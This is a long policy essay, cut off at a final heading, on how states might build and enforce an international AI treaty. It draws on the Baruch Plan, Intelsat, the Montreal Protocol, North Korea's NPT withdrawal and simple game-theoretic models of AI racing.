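In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling them. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American position. The committee relied on a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and was led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company.

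The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because the same materials and plants could be used to produce power or bombs. Their report, published in March, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safer work under licence. Anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant's stated purpose.

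The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would not gain a monopoly. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts one consultant's scenario in which the ruler of "Ruritania" throws out the authority's staff. The ruler would need about a year to build a bomb, and the other members could go to war with him during that time. The report that proposed the authority prescribed no punishments, and Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it as relying on transparency and cooperation.

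President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies than the report had, and demanded that violators face swift and certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. His speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the authority's work. Baruch argued that a state which seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate about how to respond.

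Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the punishments as unworkable. The second demand also reversed American policy. The United States had supported the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter, partly so that the Council could not send American forces into action without American consent.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. A control system would follow. The Security Council veto would remain intact, and each government would punish violators under its own laws.

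The American plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. The authority would then take over mines and plants in stages. The United States would give up its bombs only once the whole system was working, and it refused to name a date. Until then it could keep making them, and it tested one at Bikini Atoll less than a month after Baruch's speech.

The United States had what *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the process without losing much. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

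The order of steps in the Soviet proposal was just as one-sided. The Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. They had also sent most of their army home, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces in Europe.

At the end of December 1946, the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a contemporary press account, confirms that the report kept the ban on using vetoes to protect wilful violators. But the report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. The Council could not agree and sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. OSTI's *international control* calls the plan a dead letter by then. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August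 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

### Why the plan failed

Many critics at the time blamed Baruch. Time's *atomic age the inflexibles* complained that he treated any suggested change as sacrilege, and doubted that a state wicked enough to commit a major violation would submit to punishment. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought his fight was pointless, since the other signatories could act against a violator, and even declare war, whatever the Council decided. According to Wu, the Americans may also have missed an opening in 1947, when the Soviet Union suggested that the control body could make some decisions by majority vote. If these critics were right, AI negotiators should avoid a battle over the Security Council and write the response to cheating, such as cutting off chip supplies, into members' own laws in advance.

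The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle, because it would have deterred even a willing Soviet government. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring the leading states to give up something comparable at each stage. For example, the United States and China might register their largest data centres on the same day, and disclose smaller ones only after each had checked the other's first list.

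Perhaps no terms would have worked. Historians believe that after August 1945 Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and Molotov, the foreign minister, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. It also thought it could safely insist on its own terms, since the Americans estimated that the Soviet Union would need between five and 25 years to build a bomb. Anyone negotiating an AI treaty should therefore treat a government's public support for it as weak evidence that the government would sign, and should expect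 a country that is confident of its lead to insist on its own terms.

Another explanation is that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet plants to bomb. If so, the most useful preparation for an AI treaty is to develop technical methods for confirming what a data centre is doing without revealing its other secrets.

The plan may also have asked for too much. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* emphasises how reluctant states are to give up sovereignty, even when it would be in humanity's interest. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly, citing the "partial measures" that the International Atomic Energy Agency later used. For AI, this favours limiting the largest training runs over creating an agency that owns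 all the chips.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking alone would not have saved it. The evidence supports them, especially on Stalin. But the most useful lessons are about the order of steps and the methods of inspection, because designers can choose those and can't choose the leaders they will have to deal with. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a fair bargain would have been easier between equals. AI is more promising in this respect. Although the United States has about seven times China's computing power, both countries have frontier developers, and neither would have to surrender a finished superintelligence.

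### The campaign to revive it

In July 2024, the activist Rufo Guerreschi founded a campaign for a similar treaty on AI. His *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* invited non-governmental organisations to join first and states later. Guerreschi's early programme, in *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, called for a global safety agency, an agency for secure computing and a public laboratory with several hundred billion dollars. A critical mass of smaller states would help to design the treaty. In late 2025 the campaign turned instead to about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to lead a treaty with President Xi.

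By autumn 2026, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI reported $70,000 in donations and about 2,000 hours of unpaid work. It had written a 356-page memo on Trump's potential advisers and how to persuade them, met staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and held a first round table in Washington. It claimed "working channels" to four of its twelve targets. Its members were ten NGOs and no states, and it was seeking $30,000 to cover the next 90 days. The coalition has done a lot for the money, but there is no evidence that its work has brought a treaty closer.

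The Baruch model has better-known supporters than the campaign does. Guerreschi notes that Bengio has called it "an important avenue to explore" and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also suggested it, though neither belongs to the coalition.

Guerreschi argues that Trump is the main obstacle because Xi has called for global AI governance since 2023. But the United States and the Soviet Union both called for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and could not agree on terms. The campaign would have a stronger case if it could show that China would accept inspectors.

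### Intelsat

In 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The other countries joined even though the United States dominated it from the start.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that each Intelsat member's voting share depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share to 60.1%. New members could together hold no more than 17%, so that the American share would never fall below 50.5%.

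Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant some European support. For several of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but could not stop it if those three sided with Washington. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

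European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. Intelsat offered them satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to its inventions and a chance to compete for contracts. They also won a promise that the terms would be temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% however much the United States used the system, and created an assembly in which each state had one vote. By 1979, Intelsat had taken over its own management from COMSAT, an American company.

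The United States accepted this bargain because it cared most about early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use, and because everyone expected its lead to shrink. It also needed other countries to provide ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. The system covered all continents by 1969, five years after Intelsat's founding.

Intelsat did not have to solve Baruch's problem, because nobody gave up a weapon to join and the Soviet Union stayed out, later launching a small competing system. Intelsat's history is good evidence that allies will accept an unequal joint project if they get real benefits and a date for renegotiation, but it is little evidence of what a rival would accept.

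Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses Intelsat as the model for a joint AI developer. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could decide alone anything that required only a simple majority. Like Intelsat's members, allies would want a promise to reduce that share later, but they would have less reason to trust it. Forethought notes that if American dominance were growing, the United States might not be willing to trade away its future influence. The founding treaty should therefore set the date and size of the reduction, and allies should insist on having part of the computing power on their own territory before then.

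### Matching the rule to the decision

A coalition can use different voting rules for different decisions. Baruch feared that 12 months would leave too little time for debate, but a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips could cross MIRI's proposed training limit in about seven hours, which is too fast for governments to vote. They would have to agree beforehand on what justifies a shutdown, let a small panel order it by majority, and review the order afterwards.

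Strong states could more easily give up a veto over such a shutdown than over Baruch's punishments, because the owner can switch the machines back on and no army has to fight. Changes to the training limit could require the double test described earlier. The United States and China could keep a veto over new powers for the coalition, because those powers would be much harder to take back.

The members must also decide what happens if a vote fails. If the existing limit stays in place, no state can change it by blocking, whether it wants to train larger models or wants the limit cut because algorithms have improved. If the limit falls automatically each year unless members vote to stop it, a state that wants a lower limit can get one by blocking that vote.

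### How a coalition could become oppressive

One member could capture the coalition through money, staff or control of the buildings. The United States was the largest contributor to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2002, when it campaigned to remove the director-general, José Bustani, who was trying to bring Iraq into the organisation. The members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstaining. A tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he had already been replaced. The country that hosted an AI coalition's inspectors could put similar pressure on the panel that orders shutdowns.

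Officials can also do harm without any government's help. In 2001, a UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism, and governments froze his assets without a hearing. The European Union's highest court annulled the EU measure against him in 2008 because he had no real chance to answer the accusations. An AI panel could close a company or bar a researcher based on secret intelligence, and a mistaken decision might be just as hard to challenge.

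Exclusive control of advanced AI would make both dangers worse. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, clerks and engineers, who could refuse to obey. Officials with the only superintelligence might not need them. Forethought wants an international project to have a monopoly on human-level AI, but it also wants to limit the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. These aims conflict because a monopoly removes the rival developers that could resist an abuse of power.

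### Safeguards and what they cost

Members can divide power by having different bodies write limits, inspect data centres and run joint models. They can also divide control of the machines, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for atomic plants. Suppose seven countries each held a digital key, and any five keys could start the coalition's strongest model. Capturing two countries would not be enough to misuse it. But any three could keep it switched off, even during a pandemic or a cyberattack, and spies would have more sites to target. Members would need to distribute the keys before training the model, since a government that already controlled it would have little reason to share control.

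A court would let states, companies and individuals challenge the coalition's orders. It could take months to decide, so a shutdown should stay in force during the case, with compensation if the court finds the order was wrong. Judges would need to see the secret evidence too, which increases the risk of leaks. Members should prevent any single state from disabling the court. At the World Trade Organization, appointments to the appeals body needed consensus, and the United States blocked them. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new cases. An AI treaty could avoid this by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive.

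Fixed terms would prevent officials from entrenching themselves. One director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization stayed for 18 years. A single term of perhaps six years would also free officials from pleasing the governments that might reappoint them. The coalition would regularly lose experienced people in a field where few are qualified, though it could reduce the disruption by staggering their terms. Bustani was dismissed despite having a fixed term, so early dismissal should require the court to find misconduct.

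If the panel published its decisions, outsiders could check whether it treated similar cases alike, but the decisions could also reveal where a data centre is or how inspectors caught a cheat. The panel could publish its reasons and votes within a month, give the technical evidence to the court immediately, and publish that evidence a year later. In an emergency, the shutdown should come before the written reasons, because writing them takes time.

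The right to leave is the last protection for a member that can't get justice inside the coalition. It is also the most dangerous safeguard, because a departing state could take its engineers and knowledge and start a forbidden training run. The year's notice proposed for the shutdown clause would reduce that danger, but it would also keep a mistreated state in the coalition for another year. Members could instead let a state withdraw its money, staff and key from joint projects immediately, but keep it subject to the training limits and inspections for the full year.

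## Getting states to join and stay

No one can force a state to join a treaty or obey it, and members may leave, so a coalition lasts only while its members think they are better off inside it. It therefore has to make restraint more attractive to each government by penalising states that race ahead, rewarding those that hold back, or both.

### A two-state example

Suppose two equally strong states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how well a state does, in points, for each combination of choices.

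| A state's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 8 | 0 |
| Race | 10 | 3 |

If the other state holds back, a state gets 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. If the other state races, it gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 3, although each would have got 8 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

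Now suppose other countries impose a penalty worth 4 points on any state that races alone. Racing alone then yields only 6 points, compared with 8 for mutual restraint, so a state does better to hold back if the other does. But a state that holds back while the other races still gets nothing, so its choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to the other holding back. On average, restraint yields 8p and racing yields 6p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 3p. Restraint is therefore better only if the state thinks the other is more than 60% likely to hold back. Two governments that trust each other less than this could both race, even though each would prefer that neither did.

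Suppose the coalition also pays 2 points to a state left restraining alone. The expected payoff from restraint is now 8p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 6p, while the expected payoff from racing is still 3 + 3p. Restraint is therefore better if the state thinks the other is more than one-third likely to restrain. Without this payment, the coalition would have to double the penalty to 8 to get the same result. The coalition could fund the payment from the penalty if both states had left a deposit in a third country, as the suppliers do in the benefit clause described earlier.

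The example assumes that inspectors always catch a state that races alone. If they caught three in four, the penalty would average 3 points, and without the payment a state would have to be 75% sure that the other would hold back. The example also allows only one decision, while real governments can watch each other, hold back partly and change their minds. It ignores other states that might race, and companies that lobby their governments to let them. Most seriously, it ignores the possibility that a state might become so powerful by racing alone that nobody could impose the penalty.

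The points may also be wrong. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone but races if it doubts the other. It argues that a racing state risks war with its rival, loss of control over its own AI and damage to liberal democracy. If these dangers cut the value of racing alone from 10 to 6, they have the same effect as the penalty, and the coalition mainly has to reassure states that the others will hold back. But a leader who doubts the dangers will still value racing alone at 10. Sharing evidence about loss of control is therefore an easy way to make states more willing to join.

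### The number of racers and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study how competition affects safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score (capability minus safety level) wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does.

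Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the reduction only adds a risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop reducing safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

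The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to skimp on safety. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than one. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

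Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. If the five teams that don't know any team's capability were half as hostile, their risk would fall from 60% to 20%. A non-aggression commitment and benefit sharing could both reduce enmity, because they make a rival's success less frightening.

The model fixes every team's capability in advance and makes all teams equally hostile, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is also only a limited argument against inspections that could show governments how close their rivals are, because its teams cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. The inspections described earlier would avoid much of the problem, since they report only whether a member complies.

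### Agreements that nobody can enforce

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied how many countries would keep to an agreement without an outside authority to enforce it. Such an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that these agreements can achieve little when many countries share a problem.

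In a worked example published by the FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit of pollution that any country removes is worth 10 to every country, and removing q units costs a country 0.125q². A country acting alone stops at 40 units, because the next unit would cost it more than 10. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so each of k members removes 40k units.

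| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

An agreement with four members would fall apart, because each gets 5,600 but could get 6,200 by leaving while the other three stayed. With three members, each gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, so the agreement holds. In general, a member of an agreement with k members has no reason to leave only if (k − 1)(k − 3) is zero or less, so k can't be more than three, however many countries share the problem. All ten countries would be far better off if they all cooperated, but each could then raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving. The three-member agreement captures only about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

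This result depends on the strong assumptions that the countries are identical, that nobody pays anyone else to join, and that the only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members do a little less. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the number of countries in a stable agreement can range from none to all. But when many countries share a problem, large agreements tend to survive only where cooperation would achieve little anyway. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) explains that larger gains from cooperation often bring a greater temptation to leave, which only a severe penalty could deter. Severe penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so nobody believes the threat.

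AI differs helpfully from this example because two states have received about 82% of the world's AI compute. Barrett notes that full cooperation can be much harder to sustain among three or more states than between two, even when they deal with one another repeatedly. Scher and colleagues would start with only the United States and China on the council that governs their proposed agreement, and add others as necessary. But repeated dealings help only if both sides expect to need each other later, and a state close to decisive superiority may not expect this.

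Barrett also points out that a treaty binds a state only while that state is a member. If a government can withdraw without penalty, it can escape any punishment for cheating by leaving first. The penalties therefore have to apply to states outside the agreement as well.

### The Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) solved this problem for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. These chemicals, used in refrigerators, spray cans and fire extinguishers, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

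The protocol required members to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. Members later agreed to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it was keeping to the limits.

Countries believed this threat because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Without the bans, factories in non-member countries could have taken over the production that members gave up. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members never had to impose the bans, because the threat was enough. It also worked when Russia said it might not comply and the other members hinted at trade restrictions.

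Poorer states received extra time and money to comply. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. From 1990, richer members also paid into a fund that covered the agreed extra costs of complying, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. If the help was inadequate, a developing country could notify the secretariat, and the other members could not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to decide what to do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never gave states without nuclear weapons any comparable protection. Barrett doubts that money would have been enough without the trade threat, partly because the rich countries also had to be made to pay. But the money made the threat fairer to countries that could not afford to comply.

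Members of the Montreal Protocol could also change its targets quickly. They first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Tightening the limit on a listed chemical takes a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The new limit normally binds every member six months later, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each state may refuse, but the others then treat that state as a non-member when trading that chemical. An AI coalition could use a similar voting procedure to lower its training limit as algorithms improve.

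The protocol took effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Early members therefore didn't have to make costly cuts while most of the world made none.

Limiting AI is harder than phasing out CFCs because nothing can fully replace the most capable models. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes, and the protocol gave them a new market as it closed the old one. Barrett adds that the substitutes were fairly cheap compared with the harm from ozone loss, which affected every country. A government that gave up frontier AI could still use specialised models for medicine or science, but they would not offer the same economic and military advantages. Secretly building superintelligence might let a country dominate its neighbours, a much larger reward than the money it could earn by secretly making CFCs.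 Trade restrictions are also harder to apply to AI, because customs officers can stop refrigerators at the border but not AI services delivered over the internet.

### A middle-power agreement against superintelligence

A draft agreement from 2025 would use trade to stop superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China. Its drafters argue that middle powers can neither win the race nor stop it alone. A middle power could ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence, a gamble the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager". They also think time is short. Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, predicts that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies.

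Members would accept verification rules such as those in MIRI's draft treaty, and then press everyone else to accept them. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to a broad embargo and then to complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify which research triggers which response, so that non-members could predict the consequences. All members would act at the same time, to make it harder for the target to single one out for retaliation.

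In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, because the agreement would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. This provision closely resembles the force clause rejected earlier and has the same fault of giving a nervous government an excuse to attack.

The restrictions would begin only when the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. Until then, governments would sacrifice little and provoke no one by showing they were willing to take part. As membership grew, outsiders would lose more of their markets and suppliers, making joining more attractive. Eventually, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first and leaving its rival to face the rest of the world alone.

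The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Rich countries could not meet them alone, because the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea have about 30% of world output but less than 10% of the world's people. The population condition therefore gives poorer countries a real say from the start. But neither condition covers chips, so the European Union and India could start an embargo without Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, and it would barely affect American companies. MIRI argues that a coalition does not need every state if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A better starting condition would follow the Montreal Protocol and require states that control most of the chip supply chain to join first.

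#### Would the leading states give in?

Critics doubt that an embargo would stop a government that thought superintelligence was two to five years away, because such a government would accept enormous economic losses for a chance of decisive advantage. In the two-state example, any penalty for racing above 2 points makes restraint the better choice for a state when the other is also holding back. If racing alone were worth 30 points instead of 10, the penalty would have to be more than 22.

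The drafters accept much of this. They included the harsher measures for that reason, and one of them doubts the coalition will form quickly enough to avoid using any. They expect diplomatic and economic pressure to work better if it comes early, before leaders become confident of winning. If the pressure came too late, an embargo could still slow the superpowers' AI programmes and give middle powers time to strengthen their military deterrence.

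Slowing the programmes is the more promising part of this reply, because money cannot immediately replace a missing chip factory. China's experience partly supports both sides. American export restrictions have helped keep China's share of AI compute at about a tenth of the world total, but Chinese companies still train models not far behind the frontier. An embargo on the United States would start from a much weaker position, because the chips already there would keep working. It could limit the growth of American training runs, but it could not stop a run that needed only those chips.

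The appeal to military deterrence is much less convincing, because few middle powers have nuclear weapons, several depend on American protection, and a threat to attack would undermine any non-aggression commitment they had made.

#### Would the members hold together?

The United States could also retaliate without punishing every member. It could offer one a trade deal, threaten another with tariffs and remind a third that it relies on the US for its defense, until enough of them left. Acting in unison gives members little protection against such private offers and threats.

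One drafter acknowledges that members might be tempted to defect, and says there was no time to address this in the first version. The drafter suggests very heavy penalties for defection but relies mainly on leaders' convictions, arguing that leaders would be hard to tempt away if they believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence would end their country's independence.

Leaders' conviction would help, but elections can replace those leaders, and heavy penalties would hurt a country that had already suffered for its loyalty. Compensating that country would be better, just as paying the lone restrainer helped in the two-state example. At the starting threshold, members with 20% of world output would have a combined income of roughly $23 trillion a year. If each paid 0.1% of its income into a common fund, they would raise about $23 billion annually. That could replace a loss of 2%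 of national income in an economy slightly smaller than that of the Netherlands, though not in several at once. The European Union has a related tool, adopted in 2023 partly because China had blocked trade with Lithuania. It lets the EU retaliate jointly against a country that uses economic pressure on one of its members.

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, however, and money cannot replace it. The coalition would need their chip factories, and this dependence is the weakest point in the plan. Members could make it less dangerous by dropping the self-defence clause and the threat of complete isolation, and by offering the United States and China identical export terms.

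Forethought recommends nearly the opposite strategy, in which liberal democracies with influence over AI help the United States and bargain for something in return. It thinks American companies are the most likely to develop superintelligence, but that the United States needs its allies to beat China. The strategy would avoid American retaliation, but it would also speed up the race, and the allies could lose their bargaining power as soon as the United States no longer needed them.

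### North Korea's exit from the NPT

A state that joins may later decide to leave, as North Korea did. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and in 1992 admitted IAEA inspectors, who found evidence that it had not declared all its plutonium. In February 1993, the agency's board supported a demand to inspect more sites, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

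Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice, but no one else has to agree that such events have occurred. An account published by the United Nations describes what happened after North Korea gave notice in March 1993. On 1 April, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement. On 11 May, the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" it to comply. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The following year, it agreed to freeze its main nuclear plants in return for energy supplies.

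That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left four days later (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). In January the IAEA's board condemned the expulsion and insisted that the inspection agreement was still in force (IAEA, 2003).

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty immediately. It claimed to owe only one more day of notice because it had used up the rest in 1993 (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). PBS (2003) reported that North Korea called the withdrawal "self-defense" and said it planned only to generate electricity. It also demanded a non-aggression pact with the United States, according to RFE/RL.

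A new three-month notice would have ended on 10 April. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States tried to get a Security Council statement before then, but China and Russia blocked it, and the date passed with North Korea's legal status still unclear. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* warned that other states might follow. None did in the next twenty years, probably because most did not want nuclear weapons. An AI coalition could not count on the same reluctance, since nearly every government wants better AI. A non-aggression commitment that also covered non-members would at least deprive a departing state of the excuse that members threatened it.

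### Notice, returned technology and automatic penalties

The Montreal Protocol is stricter about leaving than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state must keep to the first CFC limits for four years before it can give notice, and must then wait another year. An AI coalition would need at least as long a wait. By the earlier calculations, 1,000 H100 chips could cross MIRI's training limit in about 29 days. A state with that many chips could therefore train three forbidden models during a three-month notice period.

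Even a long notice period is useful only while inspectors remain and the shutdown switches work. North Korea expelled inspectors two weeks before it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A coalition should treat expelling inspectors as a breach, whether or not the state has given notice. If a state cancels its notice and later gives notice again, the full period should start over, so that the state can't count days from the first notice, as North Korea claimed it could.

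Members may want to take back what they have shared with a state that leaves. Under American law, when the United States agrees to supply nuclear materials and equipment to a state without nuclear weapons, it must normally reserve the right to demand them back if that state tests a bomb or ends IAEA safeguards. That right is hard to use, because it is difficult to remove a working reactor from a country that refuses to give it up. Chips are easier to move, but a government that left to train a forbidden model would not return them.

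Lending technology works better than handing it over and later asking for it back, because suppliers can end access to a model or a cloud service within minutes, but nobody can take back copied model weights or what engineers have learned. Members should therefore share the most dangerous technology only as a service, even if this makes membership less attractive to states that want full control.

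Automatic penalties can apply even to a state that keeps everything, but they may not deter it if they are badly designed. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But it could negotiate a generous limit for that period or refuse to take part. Barrett argues that this penalty could not deter anyone because the offending country had to impose it on itself.

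World trade rules let the injured country impose the penalty. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that judges at the World Trade Organization found illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election. President Bush removed the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. Cutting off a country's chips would cost the enforcer more, since the supplier would lose a customer. Other coalition members should agree in advance to share that loss, or the supplier may look for reasons to delay.

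A penalty can also take effect without a vote. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a "snapback" procedure, under which earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. Governments still have to enforce an automatic penalty, which is another reason to write the coalition's penalties into members' own laws.

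The coalition must also decide whether to penalise every state that leaves. Doing so would trap a member that others had treated unfairly, and might discourage cautious states from joining. Barrett warns that tougher enforcement can lead governments to demand weaker limits. A better rule could follow the Montreal Protocol's exemption for outsiders that comply. A state that left but observed the training limit and admitted inspectors could keep buying chips, while one that shut inspectors out would lose its supply. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty similarly combines a procedure for orderly withdrawal with sanctions and asset restrictions to stop others from developing superintelligence.

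Penalties will sometimes come too late to stop a training run. Suppose a member with 10,000 H100 chips expels its inspectors on a Monday morning. The panel notices within hours that the signals from the shutdown switches have stopped, and the state forfeits its deposit that day. Under the shutdown clause, the other members have 72 hours to cut off its supply of chips, cloud services and repairs. By Thursday morning, the cluster could have trained a model at MIRI's limit. The penalties might deter a government from starting the run, but only a shutdown switch that worked without the government's cooperation could stop it.

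## What governments have agreed so far

Between August 2025 and November 2026, governments set up two UN bodies on AI, signed a treaty founding a new AI organisation and issued several political declarations. The table lists separately what they signed or formally adopted, what they only promised, and what they had carried out by early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Signed or adopted | Promised or announced | Carried out |
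|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution, 26 August 2025 | A report and a meeting every year | Panel in place since February 2026; first report and first meeting in summer 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement, 16 July 2026 | Cooperation and wider access to AI | Approval by China and Russia; not yet fully operational |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Political statement, 21 September 2026 | Common standards; exploring an international institution | No institution yet |
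| US-China steps | Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and a human role in military decisions, November 2026 | Talks in September |
| Paris declaration | Political declaration, 9 November 2026 | Common testing framework, public repository, early warnings | Too recent to judge |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Decision to draft them, 21 November 2026 | A text within two years | No text yet |

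### The World AI Cooperation Organization

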